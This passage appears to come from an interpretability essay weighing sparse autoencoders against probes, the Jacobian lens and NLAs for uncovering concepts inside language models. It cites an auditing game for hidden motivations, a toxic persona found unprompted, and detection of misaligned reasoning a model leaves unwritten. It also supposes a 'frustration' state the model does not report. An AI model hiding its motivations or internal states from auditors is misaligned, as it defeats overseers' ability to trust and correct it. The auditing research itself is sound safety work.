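The best argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody specified. A probe needs labelled examples of frustration, the Jacobian lens needs a word for it, and an NLA has to describe it in language the verbalizer can already use. An SAE needs none of these. OpenAI's researchers found a toxic persona without looking for one. A model might well have states that no English word fits, and for those, a feature with no good label would be a better lead than a fluent but wrong description.

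Neurons share this advantage, so it isn't a reason to choose SAEs over them. But an SAE can also work on the residual stream, which has no neurons, and it covers the part of the activation that the Jacobian lens leaves out. That part accounted for about 93% of a typical concept's variance in Claude.

The auditing game, however, is evidence against SAEs, because they should be especially good at finding an unspecified motivation, yet the auditors with NLAs did better. In December 2026, Lindsey also wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely to present-day safety uses, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.

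For the frustration example, it makes sense to use an SAE to find candidates and the other methods to test them. If the feature stays active through the tax forms and makes the model give up sooner, but "frustrated" doesn't appear in the lens and the self-rating doesn't change, the model may have a lasting state that it isn't ready to report, so the results don't conflict. If the lens and the NLA both indicate frustration in the failing group but the feature is inactive, the SAE has probably missed or split the concept, and it would be better to start again with a direction computed from the difference between the two groups.
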